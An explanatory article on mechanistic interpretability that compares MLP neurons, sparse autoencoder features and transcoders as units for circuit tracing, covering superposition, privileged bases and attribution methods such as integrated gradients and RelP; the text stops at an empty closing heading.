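# Neurons, sparse autoencoder features or cross-layer transcoders: choosing the unit of analysis for circuit tracing

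## What circuit tracing needs a unit for, and the units on offer

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining what a language model did on a given prompt. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies neural networks by breaking down their internal computation. Circuit tracing produces a graph whose nodes are small internal parts of the model and whose edges record how much one part influenced another on the way to the output. A researcher first has to choose which kind of part to use. One option is the neurons already in the model's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. The other options are "features", which a second network learns from the model's activations.

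Most recent fine-grained circuit tracing uses features, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that this makes neurons unsuitable for circuit tracing. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that a large share of the active features in a model's later layers are close copies of single neurons.

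In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic, the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may have done something similar, or it may have memorised a similar sentence during training. The answer is the same either way, so the only way to find out is to look inside the model and identify which parts produced "Austin", which requires choosing what to count as a part.

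### Where the neurons are

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

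Each layer changes the vector at a token position only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result.

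Two components do this in every layer. Attention moves information between positions, so that something computed at "Dallas" can reach the final word "is". The MLP then works on each position separately. If a(ℓ) is the attention output at layer ℓ and m(ℓ) the MLP output, the stream after that layer is

r(ℓ) = r(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

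Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each added vector contributed to the logit for "Austin". Calculating this for a whole MLP layer explains little, though. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) look for a finer division because, they note, components of that size play many unrelated roles across different texts.

Most recent open models use a gated MLP, a design that *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed for transformers. Its formula, with x for the vector that the MLP reads, is

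m = W_down( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The function σ differs slightly between model families. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists the "SwiGLU" version for Llama 3 and Qwen3 and "GeGLU" for Gemma 2. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before it enters the MLP.

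In Llama 3 8B, W_gate and W_up each turn the 4,096 numbers of x into 14,336 numbers. The model applies σ to the first list, then multiplies the result by the second list, entry by entry, to get a vector h of 14,336 activations. W_down turns h into the 4,096 numbers of m, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

An MLP neuron is one coordinate of h. It comes after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, and its value is

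h_i = σ(g_i) · u_i,

where g_i and u_i are the products of x with the i-th rows of W_gate and W_up. Suppose that g_i is 2 and u_i is 3. With the Swish function that SwiGLU uses, σ(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)), the gate value becomes 1.76 and the neuron's activation is 5.28. If g_i is −4 instead, the activation is −0.22, which is small but not zero. And if g_i is 2 while u_i is −3, the activation is −5.28. So a gated neuron is almost never completely off, and it can be strongly active with either sign.

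The MLP output comes one step later, and it is a sum over neurons:

m = h_1 d_1 + h_2 d_2 + … ,

where d_i is the i-th column of W_down. Each neuron thus adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation. A coordinate of m is something else, since it mixes all 14,336 neurons of the layer. The two are easy to confuse, and as Arora and colleagues point out, earlier work that compared learned features with the model's own basis took the coordinates of m as the baseline.

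Llama 3 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, and each takes a value at every token. A ten-token prompt therefore produces about 4.6 million values.

### Circuits, nodes, edges and ablation

A circuit is a small part of this computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues treat it as a sparse subgraph of the model's full computational graph. Each node is one unit at one token position, so a neuron that matters at both "Dallas" and "is" counts as two nodes. Each edge is directed, and its weight represents the earlier node's causal influence on the later one. The circuit's nodes and edges can change with the input.

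A circuit can cover either a task, with many prompts of the same form, or a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call their single-prompt version an attribution graph, because its edge weights are attributions, scores for how much one node contributed to another. Besides the active features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the candidate outputs. It has no nodes for attention. The method keeps the attention pattern fixed from the original run, so a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to "is" but not why attention moved it there.

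A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, which researchers usually test by ablation. They remove a node's contribution, run the rest of the model and see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset, so for a neuron the term h_i d_i in the sum above becomes the average activation times d_i. Arora and colleagues mostly use mean ablation because zero ablation, though simpler, may put the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Researchers can ablate everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit alone produces the behaviour, or ablate the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

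None of these definitions specifies the unit, but the results depend on it. If thirty neurons in a model each add a little to the direction that later layers use for "Texas", a graph of neurons has thirty nodes at this step. Ablating any one of them changes almost nothing, and a researcher who inspects them one at a time may not notice what they have in common. If a learned dictionary contains one vector along the same direction, a graph built from the dictionary has a single node at this step, and ablating it removes the whole step. But the dictionary may lack that vector, or have one that combines Texas with something the model represents separately, and then neurons would be the better unit.

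### Features from sparse autoencoders

The idea behind learned features is that a model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, a condition known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find these directions. It takes an activation vector v from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

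f = ReLU( W_enc (v − b_pre) + b_enc )

v̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are learned offsets. Each entry of the sparse code f is the activation of one feature, and most are zero on any given token. The matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

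Later designs change how the encoder decides which features are on. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two that recur in circuit work. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and passes a value through only if it exceeds that threshold.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues use for comparison are eight times as wide as the vectors they rebuild, and the survey mentions one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. These figures describe the dictionary, not the number of concepts in the model.

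An SAE never reconstructs its input vector perfectly. The difference, v − v̂, is the reconstruction error, and circuit tracers usually keep it as an error node so that the total still adds up. An error node can strongly influence later nodes, but it can't be interpreted. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, it also has no incoming edges, so the trace can't be followed back any further.

Researchers can attach an SAE to the residual stream, an attention output or an MLP output. In each case it describes what the model represents at that place, but not how the model computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this makes it hard to trace a circuit through an MLP. An SAE feature tends to combine very many neurons, so the path from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it runs through all of those neurons and their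 nonlinearities. A researcher can still measure the influence on one input, and might find that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates some feature after it. But the researcher would not know from this whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive on some texts where the Polish surname feature is active.

### Features from transcoders

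A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP. It has almost the same architecture as an SAE but a different target: it reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output m. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues the equations are

z = ReLU( W_enc x + b_enc )

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

with the training loss ‖m − m̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Each feature has an encoder vector in the space of the MLP's inputs and a decoder vector in the space of its outputs. It takes the place of a piece of the MLP's computation, so nothing nonlinear remains between the decoder of one feature and the encoder of a later one, apart from attention and normalisation. Along the direct path through the residual stream, the connection between two features is then a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights, and only the activation of the earlier feature varies with the prompt.

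However, that fixed number is a property of the transcoder. Shi and colleagues stress that it holds for the language model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP.

These networks are called per-layer transcoders when there is one for each layer. They are usually much wider than the MLPs they imitate. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, have 163,840 features each.

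Neurons and transcoder features both respond to the MLP's input and add a fixed direction to its output. The main difference in form is that a gated neuron reads the input x through two rows, one from W_gate and one from W_up, while a feature has a single encoder vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that this difference shrinks when the neuron is strongly active. Its activation is then close to g·u, the product of the gate row's output g and the up row's output u, which equals ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4. The product is large and positive when g + u is large, and large and negative when g − u is. They therefore split every neuron into two units by the sign of its activation. Up to sign, the positive unit's encoder is the sum of the neuron's W_up and W_gate rows, and the negative unit's is the W_up row minus the W_gate row. Both units use the neuron's column of W_down as their decoder, with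 opposite signs. Keeping only the strongest units in each layer (they recommend around 50) turns the MLP itself into a narrow transcoder that needs no separate training.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the unit behind the Dallas graph, changes where a feature writes. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. Following Ameisen and colleagues, with z(ℓ) for the features that read at layer ℓ:

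z(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

m̂(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) z(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. In a model with 32 layers, a feature that reads at layer 3 has 30 decoder vectors. The whole CLT has 528 decoder matrices, compared with 32 for a set of per-layer transcoders. Its layers also have to be trained together, because the prediction for a late MLP depends on features from all the earlier layers. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The advantage of this design is that a feature that would otherwise be repeated across layers can appear once. The CLT that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

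| Unit | Reads | Writes | Source of its weights | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | The MLP's input, through one row of W_gate and one of W_up | Its column of W_down, into the same layer's MLP output | The model itself | None, unless the researcher drops the weaker neurons |
| SAE feature | An activation vector at one place in the model | Its decoder vector, into the reconstruction of that same vector | Separate training for each place | Yes |
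| Per-layer transcoder feature | The MLP's input at one layer | Its decoder vector, into that layer's MLP output | Separate training for each layer | Yes |
| CLT feature | The residual stream at one layer | One decoder vector per layer, into the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones | Separate training, all layers together | Yes, at every layer |

### How to compare them

Ameisen and colleagues chose CLTs, but they stress that the rest of their procedure also works with per-layer transcoders or even MLP neurons. Researchers can therefore debate the choice of unit separately from the rest of the procedure, and that debate involves five main questions.

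The cross-layer transcoder has on the order of a hundred active features per token, while nearly all of a model's neurons have some non-zero value. But a circuit only needs to include the units that produce a behaviour, and there can be few of those even when most units are active.

Can people understand the units? A short graph is of little use if nobody can say what its nodes respond to.

Units differ in how closely they match the model's own computation. Neurons are part of that computation, while learned features only approximate it. A small reconstruction error does not show that the features match, because a replacement model built from features can reach the right output by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement in the steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they test for it by perturbing the model and its replacement and comparing the responses.

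An SAE or transcoder starts training from random weights, so training it again on the same model may produce a different dictionary of features. Neurons avoid this problem as long as the model stays the same.

The units also differ in how much work and computation they require. Neurons need no extra training, though someone still has to work out what they respond to. Ameisen and colleagues concede that a CLT can require considerable expense and effort up front, which is then spread over all the graphs that researchers draw with it. For SAEs, Shi and colleagues cite one open collection for the Gemma 2 models that took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

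## The argument against neurons, and the reply from privileged bases

Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so researchers need a good reason to use another unit. The usual reason is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers first noticed this in vision models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites Szegedy and colleagues, who found in 2013 that single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also cites Mu and Andreas, who reported in 2020 that a substantial fraction of neurons fired on seemingly unrelated concepts.

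Arora and colleagues credit Smolensky with the older idea that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. His chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) is about the difference between neural and conceptual readings of such networks. In this tradition, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit represents something more fine-grained than the concept.

Circuit tracers now argue against neurons on the grounds that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't reserve a neuron for each. Instead, it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. Nobody can then tell from an active neuron which of those concepts is present. Circuit tracers conclude that the nodes of a graph should be something other than neurons, because nobody could label nodes like these.

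Ameisen and colleagues gave roughly these reasons in March 2025 to explain why Anthropic's circuit tracing uses CLT features. They described the mismatch between neurons and meaningful concepts as a major obstacle, especially in language models, and named superposition as one likely cause. They still called neurons a natural choice and acknowledged that studying them had revealed interesting circuits in vision models.

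Their conclusion was milder than the argument suggests. They found that CLT features were better nodes than neurons because they made circuits shorter and easier to interpret, by enough to justify training CLTs. But they allowed that MLP neurons in the same pipeline "still produce useful insights".

Ameisen and colleagues ran one comparison with neurons. They set every neuron below some activation threshold to zero, ran the model on the rest, and counted how often its top prediction stayed the same. Neurons did worse than transcoders. However, this tests whether a model can run on its most active neurons alone, and a circuit doesn't have to meet that standard. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues never reported the simpler experiment of keeping the tracing algorithm and replacing CLT features with neurons.

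### Three concepts in two dimensions

A layer's activation space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that models represent more concepts than that by using directions that overlap a little, and that this works because most concepts are rarely active.

Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to work out by hand, with three concepts in two dimensions. Call the concepts Texas, rugby and semicolons, and place their directions 120 degrees apart:

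- Texas: (1, 0)
- rugby: (−0.5, 0.87)
- semicolons: (−0.5, −0.87)

The vector is the sum of the directions of the active concepts. A later layer tests for a concept by taking the dot product of this vector with the concept's direction and applying a ReLU. If only Texas is active, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving 1 for Texas and 0 for the others.

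| Active concepts | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Readout for Texas | Readout for rugby | Readout for semicolons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rugby | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Semicolons | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas and rugby | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither coordinate stands for a concept. The first responds to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 could come from either rugby or semicolons. The second is zero for Texas and has opposite signs for the other two. Yet the later layer recovers any single concept exactly.

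The model makes mistakes when more than one concept is active. If Texas and rugby are both active, each is read at half strength, and if all three concepts are active, they cancel out and the vector looks as if none were. The frequency of these mistakes depends on how common the concepts are. If each is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of tokens. A model that gave Texas and rugby a coordinate each and ignored semicolons would go wrong on 1% of tokens, over thirty times as often. If each concept is active on 30% of tokens, two or more are active together on about 22%, and most of the advantage is gone.

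Wide layers make superposition cheaper, because the directions need to overlap less. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit for the largest overlap among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

√( (d − m) / (m (d − 1)) )

For three directions in two dimensions, the limit is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement meets. For ten times as many concepts as a layer of Llama 3 8B has neurons, the limit is about 0.008, and two random directions in a space with one dimension per neuron typically overlap by about the same amount. If a hundred other concepts are active at once and their overlaps have random signs, their contributions add up to roughly 0.08, which is small compared with the reading of 1 from a concept that is present.

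To test whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built a small network that compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstructs the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one experiment, the network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them, at first by placing less important features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five, however rare the features were.

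The researchers generated these features themselves, so they knew how many there were. Nobody has such a count for a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### What makes a coordinate worth interpreting

Superposition can make coordinates polysemantic, but so can rotation. Suppose a layer represents only two concepts in two dimensions, with Texas at (5, 0) and rugby at (0, 5). Each concept has its own coordinate. If both vectors turn by 45 degrees, Texas becomes (3.5, 3.5) and rugby becomes (−3.5, 3.5), so both coordinates now respond to both concepts. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and turning them back recovers the original values, so nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to show that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates, while the overlap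 between directions does not.

Whether the rotation matters depends on the next operation. If that operation is multiplication by a weight matrix, the matrix can include the reverse rotation, so the two versions give the same output on every input. The coordinates are then arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to be meaningful.

The rotation does change the computation if the next operation is a ReLU on each coordinate. The ReLU leaves rugby's original vector, (0, 5), unchanged, but it turns the rotated vector (−3.5, 3.5) into (0, 3.5). Rotating that back by 45 degrees gives (2.5, 2.5), an even mixture of Texas and rugby. No later matrix can undo this in general, because the ReLU has discarded the negative coordinate.

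Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. The term comes from the 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. As Arora and colleagues summarise the definition, the architecture encourages features to align with these coordinates because it applies operations whose effect would change if the coordinates were rotated. Elhage and colleagues usually use "neuron" only for a coordinate of a privileged basis.

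The MLP activations h have a privileged basis because the model computes each neuron's activation from only one gate value and one up value. Reordering the neurons, or doubling one row of W_up and halving the matching column of W_down, would leave the outputs the same. But rotating the gate and up values before the model combines them would change the outputs.

The MLP output m has no such basis, because every component that reads the residual stream first multiplies it by a weight matrix. Llama 3 normalises the stream before this multiplication, but it does so by dividing by the overall size of the vector, which a rotation doesn't change. The learned scale for each coordinate can be folded into the matrix that follows. One could therefore rotate the whole stream by changing every matrix that writes to it and making the reverse change to every matrix that reads from it. This would change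 the coordinates of the stream, including those of m, but every neuron activation and output logit would stay the same.

Output coordinates lack a privileged basis, so we would expect them to look polysemantic even if every neuron in the layer responded to a single concept. A poor result for output coordinates is therefore weak evidence about neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the missing privileged basis is why circuits of output coordinates are about a hundred times larger than circuits of neurons.

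The same distinction limits what the toy experiment shows. Its short vector h = Wx is multiplied by another matrix without first passing through a nonlinearity, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute absolute values of features in superposition, which requires a nonlinearity, but they describe this as a demonstration in certain limited cases.

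Superposition in the residual stream is also compatible with neurons that have one meaning each. A single MLP layer of Llama 3 8B writes along 14,336 directions, one per neuron, into a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Those directions can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap even if no neuron is polysemantic.

### One gated neuron as two units

Some apparent polysemanticity comes from treating a gated neuron as one unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this by splitting each neuron by sign, and the neuron's gradient shows why this works.

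The activation is h = σ(g) · u, where g is the gate value and u is the up value. With the Swish function, σ(g) never falls below about −0.28, so a strong activation almost always requires a positive g, and h then has the same sign as u. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common.

The gradient of h shows which change to the MLP's input x would raise the activation fastest. Writing w_gate and w_up for the neuron's own rows of the two matrices, the product rule gives

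∇h = σ′(g) · u · w_gate + σ(g) · w_up.

For large positive g, σ(g) is close to g and its slope σ′(g) is close to 1, so

∇h ≈ u · w_gate + g · w_up.

If g and u are both 4, the activation is about 16 and the gradient is about 4(w_up + w_gate). If g is 4 and u is −4, the activation is about −16 and the gradient is about 4(w_up − w_gate). The two gradient directions are the neuron's effective encoders. In the negative case, the unit becomes more active as h falls, so it responds to inputs that point against w_up − w_gate.

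The dot product of the two effective encoders is ‖w_up‖² − ‖w_gate‖², which is zero when the two rows are equally long. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the encoders are close to perpendicular. The two halves of a neuron therefore respond to different things in the input, and there is no particular reason for those things to be related. The halves share an output direction, with opposite signs, so if the positive half directly raises the logit for some word, the negative half directly lowers it.

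Which half counts as positive is a convention, because reversing the signs of the neuron's row in W_up and its column in W_down swaps the two labels without changing the model's outputs.

Someone who judges a neuron by the texts on which |h| is largest mixes texts that produce positive activations with texts that produce negative ones, and may conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning when each sign has one. Arora and colleagues keep the signs separate in their circuits by adding the sign to the neuron's name. For example, L23/N8079− refers to negative activations of neuron 8079 in layer 23, which occur on the word "is" in text about state capitals.

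The effective encoders are an approximation that describes a neuron well when g and u are large and similar in size. If g is 6 and u is 1, for example, the gradient is about 6 w_up + w_gate, which points mostly along w_up. The approximation may also fail when activations are weak. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

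### Where neurons and concepts still come apart

A privileged basis encourages concepts to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. The nonlinearity favours putting a concept on a single neuron, while superposition favours spreading it out so that more concepts fit. They add that features often fail to align with neurons even where the basis is privileged. According to *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, there is a strong incentive to give each concept its own neuron when a layer has more neurons than important concepts. When there are more important concepts than neurons, they can't all have their own.

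So much depends on how many concepts a layer has to represent, which the available figures indicate only roughly. In a billion tokens of web text, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 11,614 suitable two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health", that each occurred at least 3,000 times. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units after the split by sign. If each phrase had its own unit, these phrases alone would take up more than half of the units, and they are only one kind of concept. But the model has 34 layers and doesn't need to represent every phrase in all of them. It may also represent a single concept across several layers, which makes a count for one layer hard to interpret.

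Neurons may still make good nodes even if concepts outnumber them. In the example with three concepts, a first coordinate of −0.5 could mean rugby or semicolons, but the second coordinate is 0.87 in one case and −0.87 in the other. A graph that contains both coordinates therefore has enough information to identify the concept. But someone has to interpret the coordinates together, which is much harder with thirty neurons than with two.

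The prompt also helps to interpret a neuron, because an attribution graph covers one text and most of the concepts that the neuron responds to elsewhere are irrelevant to it. If a neuron responds to both Texas and semicolons, and it is active at "Dallas" in a sentence without semicolons, it probably represents Texas there. Graphs also favour a neuron's stronger activations, which Shabalin and Piotrowski found much easier to tell apart than its full range. Using the prompt this way is less reliable for concepts that the model infers but the text never mentions, which are often what a circuit tracer is looking for.

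Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron for red in layer 22. Three polysemantic neurons were active there instead. The transcoder features at the same place each combined two to four neurons, and some of these features responded only to red. Among all the texts that activated one of the neurons, those that also activated the transcoder feature formed a clear cluster. They take this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that a transcoder can separate their meanings by recombining the neurons. They are less certain that the model itself represents the cleaner features the transcoder finds.

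## How an attribution score is computed

Building a circuit requires a score for every candidate node and edge, whichever unit the researcher has chosen. The most direct way to score a unit is to change it and see what happens to the output. Arora and colleagues test their circuits on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The parent", which should be followed by "is". To score one neuron, a researcher could run the model on "The parents", overwrite the neuron's activation with its value on "The parent", and measure how far the logit of "are" falls relative to that of "is". This method, called activation patching, takes a separate run for every unit, and Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons at every token.

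Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the slope of the output measure m (here the gap between the two logits) with respect to a unit's activation v. A single backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, gives this slope for every unit in the model. The score is the change in activation times the slope:

attribution(v) = ( v(x) − v(x′) ) · ∂m/∂v

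Here x is the original prompt and x′ is the altered one. If a neuron's activation is 5 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.2, its attribution is (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.8. When there is no natural second prompt, Arora and colleagues set v(x′) to zero, so the score becomes activation times gradient.

### When the slope at one point misleads

The estimate is exact if m is a linear function of v, but language models are not linear. Suppose m equals v until v reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. If v is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, overwriting it lowers m from 1 to 0. But the slope at v = 3 is zero, so the unit gets a score of 0. The estimate can also be too high. If m stays at 0 until v reaches 2.9 and then rises with a slope of 1, overwriting the unit lowers m by only 0.1, but the score is 3.

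*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of such errors in practice by comparing the estimates with activation patching results. The comparison used 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, Tom and Mary went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates contained almost no information about the real effects.

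Integrated Gradients (IG) replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the way from v(x′) to v(x). Writing Δv for the difference between the two activations, the version for internal units is

IG(v) = Δv · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂v dα, with the slope taken at v = v(x′) + αΔv.

In the first example, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 gives the correct effect of 1. If only v changes, the exact integral always gives the correct effect, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change.

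In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over n evenly spaced points:

IG(v) ≈ Δv · (1/n) · Σ ∂m/∂v, with the slopes taken at v = v(x′) + (i/n)Δv for i = 1, …, n.

Arora and colleagues use ten points, which in the example are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The slope is 1 at three of them, so the score is 0.9 instead of 1. The slope can change far more erratically in a deep network, and Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found IG is noisy in deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately. Ten points also require ten backward passes instead of one.

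The original IG method attributes an output to the model's inputs, and there are several ways to extend it to units inside the network. The formula above treats the unit as an input. Other versions move the whole prompt's representation gradually from x′ to x and record the slope at the unit along the way. Arora and colleagues point out that these adaptations may not keep the guarantees that justified the original method.

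### RelP: linearise the model, then take one gradient

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. Instead of sampling the slope of a nonlinear model at many points, it takes the slope of a simplified copy. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and then treats three sets of values from that run as constants:

- the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other position
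- the denominators by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream
- the nonlinear part of each neuron's gate.

The Swish function multiplies the gate value g by s = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and RelP holds s constant. For a gate value of 2, s is 0.88, so an up value of 3 still gives an activation of 2 × 0.88 × 3 = 5.28.

All activations in the copy match the original on this prompt, and only the slopes differ. But the copy can be badly wrong about large changes. If the gate value fell from 2 to −4, the real activation would become −0.22, but the frozen multiplier would give −10.6. Arora and colleagues therefore use the copy only to compute scores, and test the resulting circuits on the original model.

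Freezing s still leaves one nonlinear operation in the MLP, because each neuron multiplies its gate value by its up value. With the same gate value of 2 and up value of 3 as before, and the frozen multiplier set to 1 for simplicity, the neuron's activation is 6. Its slope with respect to the gate value is 3, so the gate value gets an attribution of 2 × 3 = 6. Its slope with respect to the up value is 2, so the up value gets 3 × 2 = 6. The two attributions total 12, twice the activation they should add up to.

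The same thing happens for any numbers. With h = s·g·u,

g · ∂h/∂g + u · ∂h/∂u = s·g·u + s·g·u = 2h.

RelP corrects this with the half rule, which divides both slopes by two. The gate value and the up value then get 3 each, and the total is 6 again. Without this rule, attribution would double at every gated MLP, so the score for a path through five of them would be 32 times too large.

The half rule makes RelP's attributions add up to the quantity they explain, a property called conservation. In a model without bias terms, and with zero as the baseline, the scores of the token embeddings sum to m. Conservation guarantees only the total. Setting either the gate value or the up value to zero would remove the neuron's whole activation of 6, so giving each 3 is a convention for sharing credit. IG makes the same split if both values grow from zero together.

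Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the parts that produced it. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method independently at about the same time and adopted the name, were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the edges between them.

### How well RelP performs

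On the GPT-2 Large test, RelP raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found improvements across eight models, though smaller ones for attention outputs. These correlations are for whole layer outputs at each token, so they don't show how accurately RelP scores a single neuron.

Arora and colleagues also tried RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. The benchmark builds circuits of many sizes from each method's scores and measures their faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The final score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. These are the results for Llama 3.1, with the ARC columns referring to school science questions:

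| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC easy | ARC challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG along the inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

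RelP's average on the benchmark equals that of attribution patching, which uses a single ordinary gradient, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method. They also report the best of several RelP variants, which may slightly overstate its performance. More importantly, the benchmark's nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, so it doesn't test RelP on neurons. The evidence for neurons comes from the subject-verb prompts, where RelP produced smaller circuits than IG.

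### Direct and total effects

RelP scores an edge in almost the same way as a node, but it takes the slope of a later unit instead of the slope of the output. For a source unit s and a target unit t,

A(s→t) = v_s · ∂v_t/∂v_s,

with the slope taken in the linearised copy. Arora and colleagues then rescale the edge to show how much of the output passes along it. If the target's activation is 6, the source contributes 1.5 of that, and the target's own attribution to the output is 2, the edge carries 2 × 1.5/6 = 0.5.

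The slope can measure either a total effect or a direct effect. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to neuron C directly and another 2 through an intermediate neuron B. The total effect of A on C is 3, and the direct effect is 1. If a graph includes the path through B and also labels the edge from A to C with the total effect, it counts the 2 twice. To get direct effects, researchers stop the gradient at the MLPs between the two units, so that only attention and the residual stream connect them.

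Arora and colleagues compared direct effects, total effects and integrated gradients on the subject-verb prompts. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and removed the weakest edges between them. With direct effects, about 100,000 edges were enough to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. Total effects and integrated gradients did worse.

### Edges between learned features

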